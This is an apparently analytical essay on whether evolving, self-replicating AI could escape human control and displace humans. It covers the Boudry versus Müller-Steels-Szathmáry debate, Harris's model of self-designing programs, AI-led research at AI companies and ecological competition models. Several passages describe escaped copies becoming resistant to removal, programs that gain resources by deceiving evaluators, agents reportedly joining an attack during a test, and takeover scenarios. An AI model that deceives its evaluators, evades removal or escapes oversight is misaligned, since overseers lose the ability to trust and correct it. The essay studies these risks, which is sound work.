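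Boudry answers that domestication was hardly ever centralised. Thousands of medieval farmers shaped their crops through separate decisions, many of them unconscious. He expects many breeders to select AI systems for different traits, as they did with dogs, because people want different things. This variety would make it less likely that all lineages become selfish. A system bred to keep people scrolling could harm them, but he compares it to a cigarette, whose addictiveness serves the company that makes it.

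The same disagreement comes up over plants. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry ask who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis for a stronger drug. Boudry thinks that suggesting the plant was in control merely redescribes what the breeders did. He argues that one could equally say poodle genes manipulate people by making poodles fluffy, but the breeders' liking for fluffy dogs already explains why there are so many. He is right that a choice remains a human choice however many people make it, and that in the Darwin Gödel Machine, unlike in Tierra, people still set the tests that decide which agents have offspring.

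His argument from diversity is less convincing, because it concerns what most lineages will be like, while the danger may come from a single one. Suppose 10,000 developers each have one chance in 10,000 per year of releasing a program that can spread by itself. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one such release in a year is about 63%, compared with 0.01% for a single developer. The variety that keeps lineages from all becoming alike also provides more chances for one of them to escape. An escaped program would also be harder to eliminate than a farmer's dangerous bull, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have already downloaded.

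### What follows an escape

Boudry thinks self-replicating AI will probably end up outside human control at some point, by accident or because someone releases it on purpose, and his argument does not rely on perfect control. He therefore accepts the third premise for at least some systems, and the question becomes how much harm they could do.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that attempts to remove such systems would select for the ones that are hardest to remove, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. If 100 of a million unauthorised copies had an inherited ability to avoid detection, and each sweep by defenders removed 99% of the others, only about one ordinary copy would remain after three sweeps. The 100 resistant copies would have gone from 0.01% of the population to nearly all of it, and any descendants would be resistant too. The sweeps would have worked if the copies had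 been identical and all detectable.

This does not require great intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which has no brain but manipulates mammals. *Robot Evolution*, a 2021 article, similarly argues that evolved robots with the intelligence of an animal could do serious harm, especially if they cooperated as ants do.

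Boudry accepts the logic of resistance but expects an arms race that neither side wins permanently. His main precedent is computer viruses. Someone who writes a new virus has an advantage until defenders recognise it, and some viruses alter their own code, yet decades of this have produced no catastrophe. A comment on Boudry's blog calls viruses and worms a natural experiment, running since the 1980s on billions of machines. Boudry adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He sees a threat to human survival only if an escaped system improved itself so quickly that nobody had time to respond.

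The record of computer viruses is reassuring about self-spreading software but is a poor guide to evolving software. Boudry and Friederich list most computer viruses as marginal cases of natural selection, because the viruses copy themselves without any source of variation. When a virus improves, it is usually because a person has written a better one. Defenders have therefore had decades of practice against human programmers but hardly any against programs that adapt as they spread. But a virus can hide in a small file, while a large model needs a lot of computing power, so the computers' owners or their electricity supplier might notice it sooner.

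Boudry also admits an exception to his rule about extinction, which is that early humans wiped out many large animals. He explains this as a contest between a clever species and duller ones, and says that escaped AI would instead face domesticated AI working for people. This is plausible, but human safety would then depend on the domesticated AI being both strong enough and reliable.

A reader of Boudry's essay offers a different reason for calm. Feral dogs differ from wolves because they keep the short jaws and much of the friendliness that people bred into their ancestors, so an escaped AI system might also keep most of its docility. It probably would for a time, but selection would then act against any trained habit that slowed its spread. Someone who released a system deliberately could also train the docility out of it first.

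Resistance might also evolve faster in software than in animals. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), the biologist Rob Brooks compares AI systems to bacteria that pick up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria. An AI system could similarly find useful code on the internet instead of relying on a chance mutation. Brooks thinks that breeder-like control would make a catastrophe less likely, but that escape would always be possible.

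### The letters of July 2026

Boudry's essay, which also came out in May in Quillette as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), became the basis for a short commentary in the *Proceedings*. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered it on 2 July in *Reply to Boudry* (2026). They begin with the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under this principle, where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Because some experts consider the collapse of society possible, the three scientists want policy to address the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion.

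In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that this principle tends to ignore the harm done by forgoing a technology. He blames it for deaths from air pollution caused by fossil fuels that nuclear power could have replaced, though he is open to a narrower rule for catastrophic and irreversible risks. This exchange is about how to act under uncertainty and gives no reason to think that control is more or less secure than before.

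The argument about testing bears more directly on the third premise. Müller and colleagues say that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. Boudry replies that breeders did the same for thousands of years, but Müller and colleagues have the stronger argument. Suppose a system fails once in 100,000 uses. A developer who tests it 10,000 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure, yet ten million uses would produce about 100 failures. Breeders could tolerate such odds because a poisonous potato harms only those who eat it, and growers can discard the variety. If the failure is that a self-copying program escapes, one may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

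They also argue that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, whether it arises from evolution or from training. Boudry thinks apparent deception in language models is mostly imitation of human writing. In biology, deception helps the deceiver survive or reproduce, and he sees no comparable benefit for a language model. If anything, deceiving works against the model, because companies retrain models that deceive. This fairly describes selection against deception that companies detect, but it does not apply to deception they miss.

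To judge how close the danger is, Müller and colleagues cite the tests in which models copied themselves, in some cases by breaking into other computers. They acknowledge that these abilities did not evolve, but think the abilities could make uncontrolled evolution possible. That is a reasonable reading. The tests support the claim that escape is becoming easier, but they don't show whether copies would last long enough outside a laboratory for selection to change them.

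The argument over a "Wuhan moment" is less informative. Müller and colleagues had asked in their April paper whether one was approaching, and the Flemish academy to which Steels belongs repeated the phrase in a press release (KVAB, 2026). Boudry objected that the COVID-19 virus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, whereas AI has always been domesticated. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant that people knew the routes by which new diseases emerge and could have regulated them more strictly. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes. On either reading, the comparison is a warning about neglect and is no evidence of how far AI has evolved.

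### How a loss of control would show

Both sides want to ban the release of self-replicating agents, but the exchange of letters does not settle how anyone would recognise that selection had escaped human control. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter published eight days after the reply to Boudry, propose that regulators assess whether a system and its surroundings contain a complete evolutionary loop. They would check for five properties:

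- The system can copy itself or start new instances without help.
- Its prompts, memories, tools, code or policies carry over to later instances.
- It has ways of changing what carries over, such as rewriting its code or merging models.
- Something favours some variants over others, whether a test score, popularity with users or the ability to avoid removal.
- It has access to the outside world, for instance through a web browser, cloud computing or a robot.

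Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact systems to keep lineage records of everything heritable, including prompts and memories. They would allow a system's release only if it could not obtain cloud computing by itself or deploy itself unsupervised, each variant had a signature that its developer could revoke, and the system passed shutdown tests planned in advance.

These conditions are easier to enforce than a general warning, although most are yes-or-no rules rather than measured quantities. The five properties show only that a system could evolve. A careful breeding programme might have all five while people still decided which variants to keep. To detect a shift to uncontrolled selection, investigators would need to know why some variants leave more copies than others.

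| What to observe | If people control selection | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts new copies | Identifiable people or firms, or systems acting within limits they set | Earlier copies, on machines that nobody assigned to them |
| What happens when people stop paying | The number of copies falls | The number holds steady or rises |
| Which variants spread | Those that users or developers prefer | Those that last longest or copy fastest, even if nobody wants them |
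| What removal does | The variant disappears | The surviving copies are harder to remove |

No single row would be enough. A computer worm can start its own copies and keep spreading after everyone wants it gone, but if the copies are identical, selection cannot favour some over others. The clearest evidence would be a population of unauthorised copies that replaced its losses over many generations while inherited differences made some variants more common. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* (2022) similarly argues that computers could succeed humans only if they replicated entirely without human intervention and kept getting better at it.

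In August 2026 the evaluation organisation METR reported that about 700 agents in an OpenAI security test had joined an attack on the software platform Hugging Face the month before. The incident shows that supervision can fail even during a test that people are supposed to be watching. It is not evidence of inherited traits, because nobody has shown that the agents got this behaviour from earlier escaped agents that had left more copies because of it.

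Lineage records would miss two cases. The first is escaped copies, which would have no records, so investigators would have to work out their ancestry from captured copies, much as biologists reconstruct the spread of a virus from samples. The second is the gradual handover that Hendrycks describes. If a company let its AI systems decide which new versions to build and keep, an employee could still sign for every release, and the records would show a domesticated population long after people had stopped making those decisions.

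## How selection works when systems design their successors

The projection relies on software that improves itself. In biology, selection works on small random mutations, most of which bring no benefit. An AI system that designs its successor, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, makes deliberate changes, which can alter far more in a single step and usually have a goal. Evolutionary theory can still describe a population of such systems, but its best-known prediction, that mean fitness rises over time, does not hold for them without further assumptions.

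### The Price equation

In the early 1970s George Price, a theorist working in London, derived an equation that splits any change in a population's average into two parts. One part comes from selection and the other from differences between parents and their offspring:

Δz̄ = Cov(f, z) / f̄ + E(z′ − z)

Here z is the value of a trait, f is fitness, f̄ is the population's mean fitness, and z′ is the average z among an individual's offspring. The covariance is positive if individuals with a higher z tend to leave more offspring, so the first term gives the effect of selection. The second term is the average difference in z between offspring and parent, weighted by each parent's number of offspring.

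If the trait is fitness itself, its covariance with fitness is the variance in fitness. The first term is then that variance divided by mean fitness, which is never negative.

Suppose a population contains equal numbers of two types of program. Type X leaves one copy in each generation and type Y leaves three, so mean fitness is 2 and the variance is 1. Selection therefore adds 0.5. If all copies are exact, the second term is zero and mean fitness rises to 2.5. If instead half of Y's copies come out as X, Y's offspring are on average 1 less fit than their parents. Three quarters of all offspring come from Y, so the second term is −0.75 and mean fitness falls to 1.75, even though Y still leaves three times as many offspring as X.

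| | Parents | Offspring, exact copies | Offspring, half of Y's copies become X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of X | 50% | 25% | 62.5% |
| Share of Y | 50% | 75% | 37.5% |
| Mean fitness | 2 | 2.5 | 1.75 |

With exact copying, mean fitness must rise as long as the types differ. This is a simple version of what Fisher in 1930 called the fundamental theorem of natural selection, though biologists have long debated how the theorem applies to real organisms. In the example, mean fitness would reach 2.8 after another generation and then approach 3, but it could not pass 3 because selection only makes existing types more common. Mutation supplies new types, but it also means that mean fitness no longer has to rise. Here it rises only if less than a third of Y's copies turn into X.

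The Price equation holds whether the differences between parents and offspring are random or designed, but the second term can be large and positive when successors are designed. If each program in the example designed successors that left one more copy than it did, mean fitness would rise by 1.5 in one generation, with 0.5 coming from selection and 1 from design. If all the programs were alike, selection would contribute nothing and design would still contribute 1. Rapid improvement in AI systems is therefore not evidence of selection.

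### Programs on an endless tree

Kenneth Harris's *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) adapts the biological theory to designed changes. It starts from a biological case in which small mutations ruin most of the most fertile type's offspring, so a less fertile type that tolerates mutation can outgrow it. For example, a type that leaves three offspring, of which 40% work, averages 1.2 working offspring, while a type that leaves two, of which 90% work, averages 1.8. Experiments with viruses have confirmed the effect.

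In biology, mutations are roughly reversible, so a population tends to settle into a balance between selection and mutation. Harris sees no reason to expect such a balance among self-designing programs. The number of programs that would fit in one terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits. Nearly all of them would crash or run forever without producing a result, but many of the rest can probably design other programs. He therefore treats possible programs as nodes on an infinite tree, with branches from each program to the successors it might design. A lineage never returns to an earlier program.

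The model depends on two quantities, design probability and fitness. The design probability Q is the chance that a given program will propose a given successor. The program's code and the computer that runs it determine Q, so people do not control it. Fitness here means the computing resources that people allocate to a program's descendants. People might base this allocation on the program's score on a task or on their own opinion of the program. A program that often crashes before designing anything will have lower fitness.

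If y is the amount of each program in a generation, the next generation is

y_n(t+1) = Σ_m Q_nm f_m y_m(t).

Each program m produces a total amount of successors equal to its current amount times its fitness, divided among them according to their design probabilities. For example, if a program has fitness 2 and proposes one successor 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, each unit of it produces 1.4 units of the first and 0.6 units of the second. A program's share of the AI population is its amount divided by the total.

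These rules do not guarantee that fitness rises. Suppose each program can design only one successor, which is half as fit. Fitness then falls towards zero, because people can allocate resources only among existing programs, and each generation contains just one. A capable system might design a worse one because, as Harris points out, a temporary decline may be a necessary step towards a better design. The best agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine had such declines in its ancestry.

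### Why early growth can mislead

Since fitness can fall and recover, the number of descendants a program has in the next generation may say little about its later success. Harris measures long-run success by what he calls the lineage exponent, which despite its name is a growth factor per generation. If one unit of program n has Z_n(s) units of descendants after s generations, its lineage exponent is

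g_n = lim Z_n(s)^(1/s), as s goes to infinity.

This equals the geometric mean across generations of the average fitness of the program's descendants. A lineage whose average fitness alternates between 1 and 4 quadruples every two generations, so its exponent is 2. The ordinary average, 2.5, would overstate its growth.

Suppose design A grows 1.5-fold every generation, while design B grows 1.2-fold per generation for the first five generations and 2-fold per generation after that. Both start with one unit.

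| Generation | Amount of A | Amount of B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 2.5 | 25% |
| 8 | 25.6 | 19.9 | 44% |
| 9 | 38.4 | 39.8 | 51% |
| 15 | 438 | 2,548 | 85% |
| 20 | 3,325 | 81,537 | 96% |

A grows faster than B through generation five, when it is three times as common, but B overtakes it at generation nine. B's exponent is 2 and A's is 1.5, so A's share eventually shrinks towards zero. Both exponents are limits, so they don't depend on the first five generations or any other finite start.

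But people set fitness in this model. If they had stopped giving B computing power after five generations, its lineage would have ended and its exponent would have been zero. A lineage exponent therefore depends on what people keep rewarding as well as on what the programs can design. Nobody can observe it in advance, so it is more useful for proving what could happen than for predicting which of today's systems will have the most descendants.

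Harris's takeover criterion generalises the example. If an AI population consists of two groups, the first group's share approaches 100% when its lowest long-run growth factor exceeds the second group's highest. The criterion compares these values because growth may fluctuate for ever. If only the highest values differ, the group with the higher one will repeatedly come close to taking over, but the other may repeatedly recover. Equal long-run growth factors do not guarantee that both groups survive. If one group has a constant fitness of 1 and another has a fitness of t/(t+1) in generation t, both have a long-run growth factor of 1, but the second group's share still approaches zero.

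A program's exponent can never be lower than that of any of its descendants, because their descendants are also its own. Exponents can therefore only stay the same or fall along a line of descent. A branch whose exponent has fallen below that of the original program may still flourish for many generations, but its share of the population eventually goes to zero.

One of Harris's examples shows how early this can happen. The first program has fitness 1, and its two possible successors have fitnesses of 0.5 and 1.5. Each later design step raises or lowers fitness by half as much as the step before. The weaker successor's descendants can approach a fitness of 1 at best, while the stronger one's can approach 2, so every lineage that begins with a step down dies out. With A and B, a slow start did no lasting harm because much better designs were still reachable.

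### When fitness has to rise

One way to prevent a lasting decline is to require that each program have at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a successor no less fit than itself. Long-run growth per generation is then at least η times the highest fitness that any program can reach. This guarantee is weak, since if η is 0.1 and the highest fitness is 2, the floor is only 0.2, and mean fitness can still rise and fall forever.

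Harris gets a much stronger result from a condition he calls η-locking. Each program must have at least an η chance of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only copies of itself, so no later design error can affect that line. If the fitness that programs can reach also has an upper limit, mean fitness must converge to that limit.

The proof compares locked copies with everything else. Let η again be 0.1 and the highest fitness be 2. A design that reaches 2 turns a tenth of its offspring into locked copies, which then double every generation. That leaves at most 1.8-fold growth per generation for everything else, so everything else shrinks relative to the locked copies by at least a tenth each generation. After 50 generations, its size relative to the locked copies is less than 1% of what it was. The same argument works for any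 threshold close enough to the maximum, even if no program ever reaches the maximum.

As a side effect of the result, locked copies take over the population, so almost every program reproduces itself exactly and designs nothing new. Selection had a similar outcome in Schmidgall and Hays's pole-balancing experiment.

An archive of old versions, like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, might provide something close to locking. But the theorem also requires that a copy's fitness never change, and it may fall if people stop wanting the task the copy is good at. A system that tried to pass on only its goals would not satisfy the theorem's conditions either, since its successors could differ from it in every other way.

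The upper limit on fitness also matters. Without it, a new design might be so successful that its offspring outnumber all earlier locked copies, even though most of those offspring are failures. If 10% of its offspring were locked copies, 1% led to a still more successful design and the other 89% were failures, failures could make up nearly 89% of the population generation after generation. Mean fitness would still grow without limit because of the few successes.

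Maximum fitness does not guarantee that the systems are good for people. If a program's effect on human welfare is bounded and varies continuously with its fitness, the expected effect settles at the average for programs of the highest fitness, which could be high or low. If one bad program can cause a catastrophe, the risk may be unacceptable even when the share of bad programs shrinks toward zero.

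### Why deception can spread

When people allocate resources by judging programs themselves, a program can gain either by being useful or by seeming useful. Harris treats these as separate traits whose contributions to fitness add up:

f = f_C + f_D

Total fitness is the sum of f_C, which comes from genuine capability, and f_D, which comes from deceiving the evaluators. He assumes that the two traits vary independently, so a deceptive program is neither better nor worse than an honest one at designing capable successors. Under η-locking and bounded fitness, total fitness converges to its maximum, which requires both parts to reach theirs. The population therefore ends up as capable and as deceptive as possible.

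Suppose capability can add up to 1.5 to a program's fitness and deception up to 0.5. The best honest program has a fitness of 1.5, while an equally capable program that also deceives can reach 2. If the two start out equally common and copy themselves exactly, the honest program's share falls to about 5% after ten generations. The deceptive program gains an advantage when its evaluators give it more resources than they would if they knew the truth, even though nobody has to design it to deceive and it needs no wish to survive.

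Human control over selection is not enough to prevent this process, because people decide who gets resources throughout it. This is a problem for the comparison with dog breeding. Breeders can select for friendliness because they can see which dogs bite, but selecting systems on appearances rewards any system that can hide its faults.

The conclusion holds only if deception brings a net gain. If evaluators usually catch it and withdraw support, f_D is negative and selection works against deception. If deception takes effort away from useful work, the two traits are no longer independent and the fittest program may deceive only a little. The theorem gives conditions under which deception spreads, but it is not evidence that today's systems meet them.

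Harris suggests allocating resources by performance on well-defined computational tasks, without human judgement. Programs might still score well without doing what the test's designers intended (reward hacking), but they would gain nothing by fooling a human evaluator. But people also want qualities such as honesty and good judgement, which are hard to test automatically. Leaving those qualities out of the score would remove one incentive to fake them, but it would also remove any selection for programs that have them.

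### What the model leaves out

The systems in the model do not communicate, form coalitions or respond to rival lineages, and they and people do not adapt to each other. A program's design probabilities do not depend on the rest of the population. Lineages never merge, although real AI models can have two parents. Harris acknowledges these simplifications and calls his conclusions provisional.

Some of the omissions could strengthen the result about deception. Systems that noticed how evaluators worked could adjust their behaviour, and systems that communicated could help one another get past a check. But people would also learn from their mistakes and improve their tests, and the equations don't show which side would gain more.

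The model's most important limit for the displacement argument is that it describes shares among AI systems, not between AI systems and humans. Humans appear only as the people who allocate computing power. A lineage could take over in Harris's sense, with no others left, and still consist of a thousand copies in a single data centre. Since people set fitness, they could also end every lineage by setting it to zero. The model supports the claim that people may end up breeding systems they would not knowingly have chosen, but it does not show whether those systems could multiply against people's wishes or use resources that people need.

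### How much of the design work AI does

In the model, a program designs its successors without human help. AI companies have not reached that point, but their systems do a fast-growing share of the work. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic's Claude models "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is level AL4 on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human is involved. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so AI did at least large parts of it under close direction.

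None of the work Anthropic measured was at AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a system at that level would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution by itself. Anthropic compiled the index from its own records, such as Slack messages, so the figures are a self-assessment.

For most of this work, software also did the supervising. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time. An automatic monitor checked every action, and in August it blocked about 21,000 of a billion decisions, or one in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for review, and people looked at about 50 of them.

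The first outside assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came in November after an 11-week investigation in which researchers saw internal benchmark scores and interviewed staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. They ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

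These estimates are uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes models from other companies. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make checking harder but argues that the details could help other developers go faster.

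Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, while the models improved about twice as fast. Some staff may have overestimated the benefit. Large individual gains could also have a modest overall effect if projects still have to wait for experiments to finish or for people to decide what to try next.

80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a warning threshold that Anthropic set for itself, the point at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. The company said in August that its models had not reached this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

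Agents' progress on research tasks is uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% of the time at launching them.

Coming up with new ideas appears to be harder for AI. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether recent models could invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had developed and the models had never seen. The best attempts used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time and achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. This early result relies on a comparison with a single technique, so it may not be typical of research as a whole. Still, it fits the general picture that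 AI contributes more to carrying out research than to inventing new approaches.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published at the end of November, reaches a similar judgement. AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. So people currently influence both the design probabilities and the allocation of resources. The model of self-designing programs describes a stage that the industry may be approaching, and its results apply only loosely to systems that people and AI design together.

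### Whether the improvement sustains itself

If better systems speed up research, and the research produces still better systems, progress might keep accelerating. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong this feedback has to be. They ask when AI progress would accelerate without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers or training compute. In their basic model, this happens if

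s + r × c > 1.

The letters s, r and c stand for elasticities, which give the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The first, s, is the direct effect of existing algorithmic efficiency on the discovery of further improvements. It is below 1 if good ideas become harder to find. The second, r, is the effect of AI capability on discovery, and the third, c, is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capability.

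Suppose s is 0.4, r is 0.5 and c is 0.8. The total is 0.8, so making algorithms 10% more efficient speeds up discovery by about 8%. The pace of discovery grows more slowly than the stock of past progress, so the percentage growth rate falls. If AI became more useful in research and r rose to 1, the total would be 1.2 and the growth rate would rise.

Using real data, Cunningham and colleagues find that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark performance, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual effect since coding agents appeared is 9%, although it seems to be increasing. This estimate relies on reported productivity gains among engineers, so the gap between 9% and the 15% threshold is much less certain than it looks.

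An acceleration that sustained itself for a while could still stall. If a process has two necessary parts that each take 50 units of work, and AI cuts the work for one of them tenfold, the total falls from 100 to 55. Even if AI eliminated the work for that part, 50 units would remain, so the whole process could never become more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of model training than others, which makes temporary spurts likely. Shortages of human judgement, data or chips for experiments could also limit acceleration. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, but this finding covers only one company and a short period.

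AI systems might also become much better at improving algorithms without becoming equally good at other work. Progress could then accelerate inside AI companies while most of the economy changed little, and agents would gain little ability to run the mines, factories and power stations that their hardware depends on. The feedback doesn't require a reproducing population either. A company with one line of models and no competitors could go through the whole acceleration without selection, and the second term of the Price equation would account for all the change.

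## Whether faster copying would displace humans

The fourth premise is that agents compete with humans for limited resources and win. Fast copying alone does not make this happen. Suppose a million agents double in number every year while the human population stays at 8.2 billion. Agents outnumber people after about 13 years, and after 20 years people make up less than 1% of the total. This displacement is only relative, because there are still 8.2 billion people. For human numbers to fall as well, agents must take enough of something that people need.

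### When one population excludes another

Ecologists describe competition with a pair of equations named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. Each population grows more slowly as it fills its environment, and more slowly still as the other population uses up what it needs. For H humans and A agents, the equations are

dH/dt = r₁H (1 − (H + α₁₂A) / K₁)

dA/dt = r₂A (1 − (A + α₂₁H) / K₂).

The growth rates of humans and agents without crowding are r₁ and r₂. K₁ is the number of humans the environment could support without agents, and K₂ is the number of agents it could support without humans. α₁₂ is the effect of one agent on human growth, relative to the effect of one more human. If α₁₂ is 0.2, five agents slow human growth as much as one more human does. Similarly, α₂₁ is the effect of one human on agent growth, relative to the effect of one more agent.

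When only a few humans remain in a world full of agents, H is close to zero and A equals K₂, so the human population grows at a rate of r₁(1 − α₁₂K₂/K₁). The humans die out if α₁₂K₂ is greater than K₁, because this rate is then negative. Similarly, a few agents in a world full of humans can multiply if α₂₁K₁ is less than K₂. When both conditions hold, agents can spread from small numbers, and humans cannot recover once they are rare.

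Engineers have borrowed these equations to help robots work out where they are, and *Coevolution Based Adaptive Monte Carlo Localization (CEAMCL)* notes that the two limits and the two effects lead to four possible results:

| Effect of agents on humans | Effect of humans on agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| α₁₂K₂ > K₁ | α₂₁K₁ < K₂ | Agents exclude humans |
| α₁₂K₂ < K₁ | α₂₁K₁ > K₂ | Humans exclude agents |
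| α₁₂K₂ < K₁ | α₂₁K₁ < K₂ | Both persist |
| α₁₂K₂ > K₁ | α₂₁K₁ > K₂ | One excludes the other, depending on how they start |

Suppose the Earth could support 10 billion humans or 100 billion agents, and α₂₁ is 1. If α₁₂ is 0.2, then α₁₂K₂ is 20 billion, twice the human limit, and humans die out. If α₁₂ is 0.02, then α₁₂K₂ is 2 billion, and the two populations settle at about 8.2 billion humans and 92 billion agents. Humans are then about 8% of the total, although their population is only 18% below its limit.

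The growth rates r₁ and r₂ do not appear in the conditions. In the second case, if agents copied themselves a hundred times faster, the populations would reach the same levels sooner. Even in the first case, copying speed matters only until agents have filled their environment. After that, if the human growth rate r₁ is 2% a year, the last humans decline by about 2% a year, so their number halves every 35 years. Growth rates can affect the outcome only in the fourth row, where a population that gets established first may keep the other out.

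The outcome depends mainly on how far the two populations' needs overlap. *Evolution equations with applications to population dynamics* (2021) considers a population that can use only some of its competitor's resources. It gives the competitor's effect on this population (α₁₂) as at least 1, and the reverse effect (α₂₁) as less than 1. Humans would be in this weak position if agents used everything that people need and could also live on things that people cannot use. Agents would then exclude humans whenever the environment could support more agents on their own (K₂) than humans on their own (K₁).

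The equations leave out much, including where individuals live and how they move. *Competitive Exclusion in an Artificial Foraging Ecosystem* (Stevenson, 2022) simulated two kinds of forager that fed on the same renewable resource but grew at different rates. They could coexist only within narrow ranges of conditions, which depended partly on their growth rates. So reproductive speed can matter in a more realistic model, though overlap in resource use still creates the competition.

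### A model in which growth rates matter

The equations also give each population a fixed limit, whereas people and agents might both keep raising theirs. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, leave limits out. In their model, AI systems go through repeated cycles of training and deployment, with roughly 25 to 120 cycles in a human generation. In each cycle, a system either spends some of its resources on a service to people or puts everything into making more copies. Human growth per generation is then

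γ + Λ [fβ₊ − (1 − f)β₋].

Here γ is human growth without AI, f is the share of AI activity that helps people, β₊ is the benefit of that activity, and β₋ is the harm from the rest. Fast copying matters in the model because Λ, which measures people's exposure to AI, rises with the number of AI systems per person. With 50 cycles in a human generation, an AI population that grows by 1% per cycle grows by 64% over the generation.

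Suppose γ is 0.1, β₊ and β₋ are both 0.3, and Λ cannot exceed 1. Once AI systems vastly outnumber people, human numbers hold steady if exactly a third of AI activity is helpful. If the share is higher, both populations grow without limit, but if it is lower and the AI population can outgrow people without human help, human numbers fall towards zero.

Copies of one model can all fail together, so selection may favour some helpfulness if people prefer to restore systems that have helped them. But this effect is limited when restoration is the only reward for helping. If failures occur in 2% of cycles and helping takes 10% of a system's resources, selection favours helpful activity at most 20% of the time, even if people never restore an unhelpful system by mistake. In the example above, the human population would then shrink by about 8% per generation.

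The outcome is different if AI systems need people to recover from failures. As the human population declines, it becomes less able to restore these systems. Repeated failures then reduce the AI population, and the harm it does fades before the human population reaches zero. This supports the earlier point that agents that need people to make and repair their hardware could not simply replace humans.

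Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions because the quantities involved are hard to estimate. Their model assumes that AI activity which doesn't help people harms them, without deriving that harm from any particular resource. It therefore shows what would happen if people and agents competed, but it isn't evidence that they would.

### What both populations need

Humans need food, clean water, breathable air, shelter and other people, while agents need chips, electricity and cooling. Meeting these needs often takes the same energy, land and materials. A solar farm can occupy land that would otherwise grow wheat, and a power station can burn natural gas that a factory would otherwise have turned into fertiliser. Homes and data centres both use steel and copper.

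Biofuels have already created this kind of indirect competition, because farmers can grow crops such as maize for fuel instead of food. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) cites the role of biofuels in recent famines as a warning. The economy could grow enormously, for instance through virtual goods, while food remained scarce. People whose incomes were tiny compared with everyone else's might then be unable to afford enough to eat.

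The same paper also describes a difference in materials that would reduce competition between humans and machines. Human bodies are made of common elements that nature recycles fairly well, while most machines contain nonrenewable materials that are becoming harder to obtain. A shortage of those materials would limit machines without directly limiting people.

How much agents would compete with humans for resources depends largely on where they get their energy and hardware. A solar-powered data centre in a desert takes very little from the food supply, but one on irrigated farmland takes more. The sunlight reaching the Earth carries thousands of times as much energy as people use, so agents could multiply a great deal without taking energy from humans. Whether they did would depend on cost, and land near existing cities and power lines is often cheaper to develop than a remote desert.

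### How much power each population uses

Energy is the easiest to measure of the needs that humans and artificial agents share. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, or about 55 gigawatts on average. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so the bodies of 8.2 billion people use about 820 gigawatts, nearly 15 times as much.

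Data centres' electricity use grew by 17% in 2025. At that rate, it would match the power use of all human bodies in about 17 years. The agency projects slightly slower growth, to 950 terawatt-hours in 2030. If growth continued at that pace, the match would take about 20 years.

These figures overstate the competition between agents and people for two reasons. Agents use only part of the 55 gigawatts, because data centres also handle email, banking and video. People also use far more energy in homes, transport and industry than in their bodies. The IEA equates 13 exajoules a year with 3% of the energy that the world's consumers use, which implies a total of about 14,000 gigawatts. This is about 17 times what human bodies use and 250 times what data centres use.

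The comparison is also between different kinds of energy, since bodies need food and chips need electricity. Data centres could use 820 gigawatts from new solar farms on uncultivated land without reducing anyone's food supply, but if they used half as much from gas that fertiliser factories needed, many people might go hungry.

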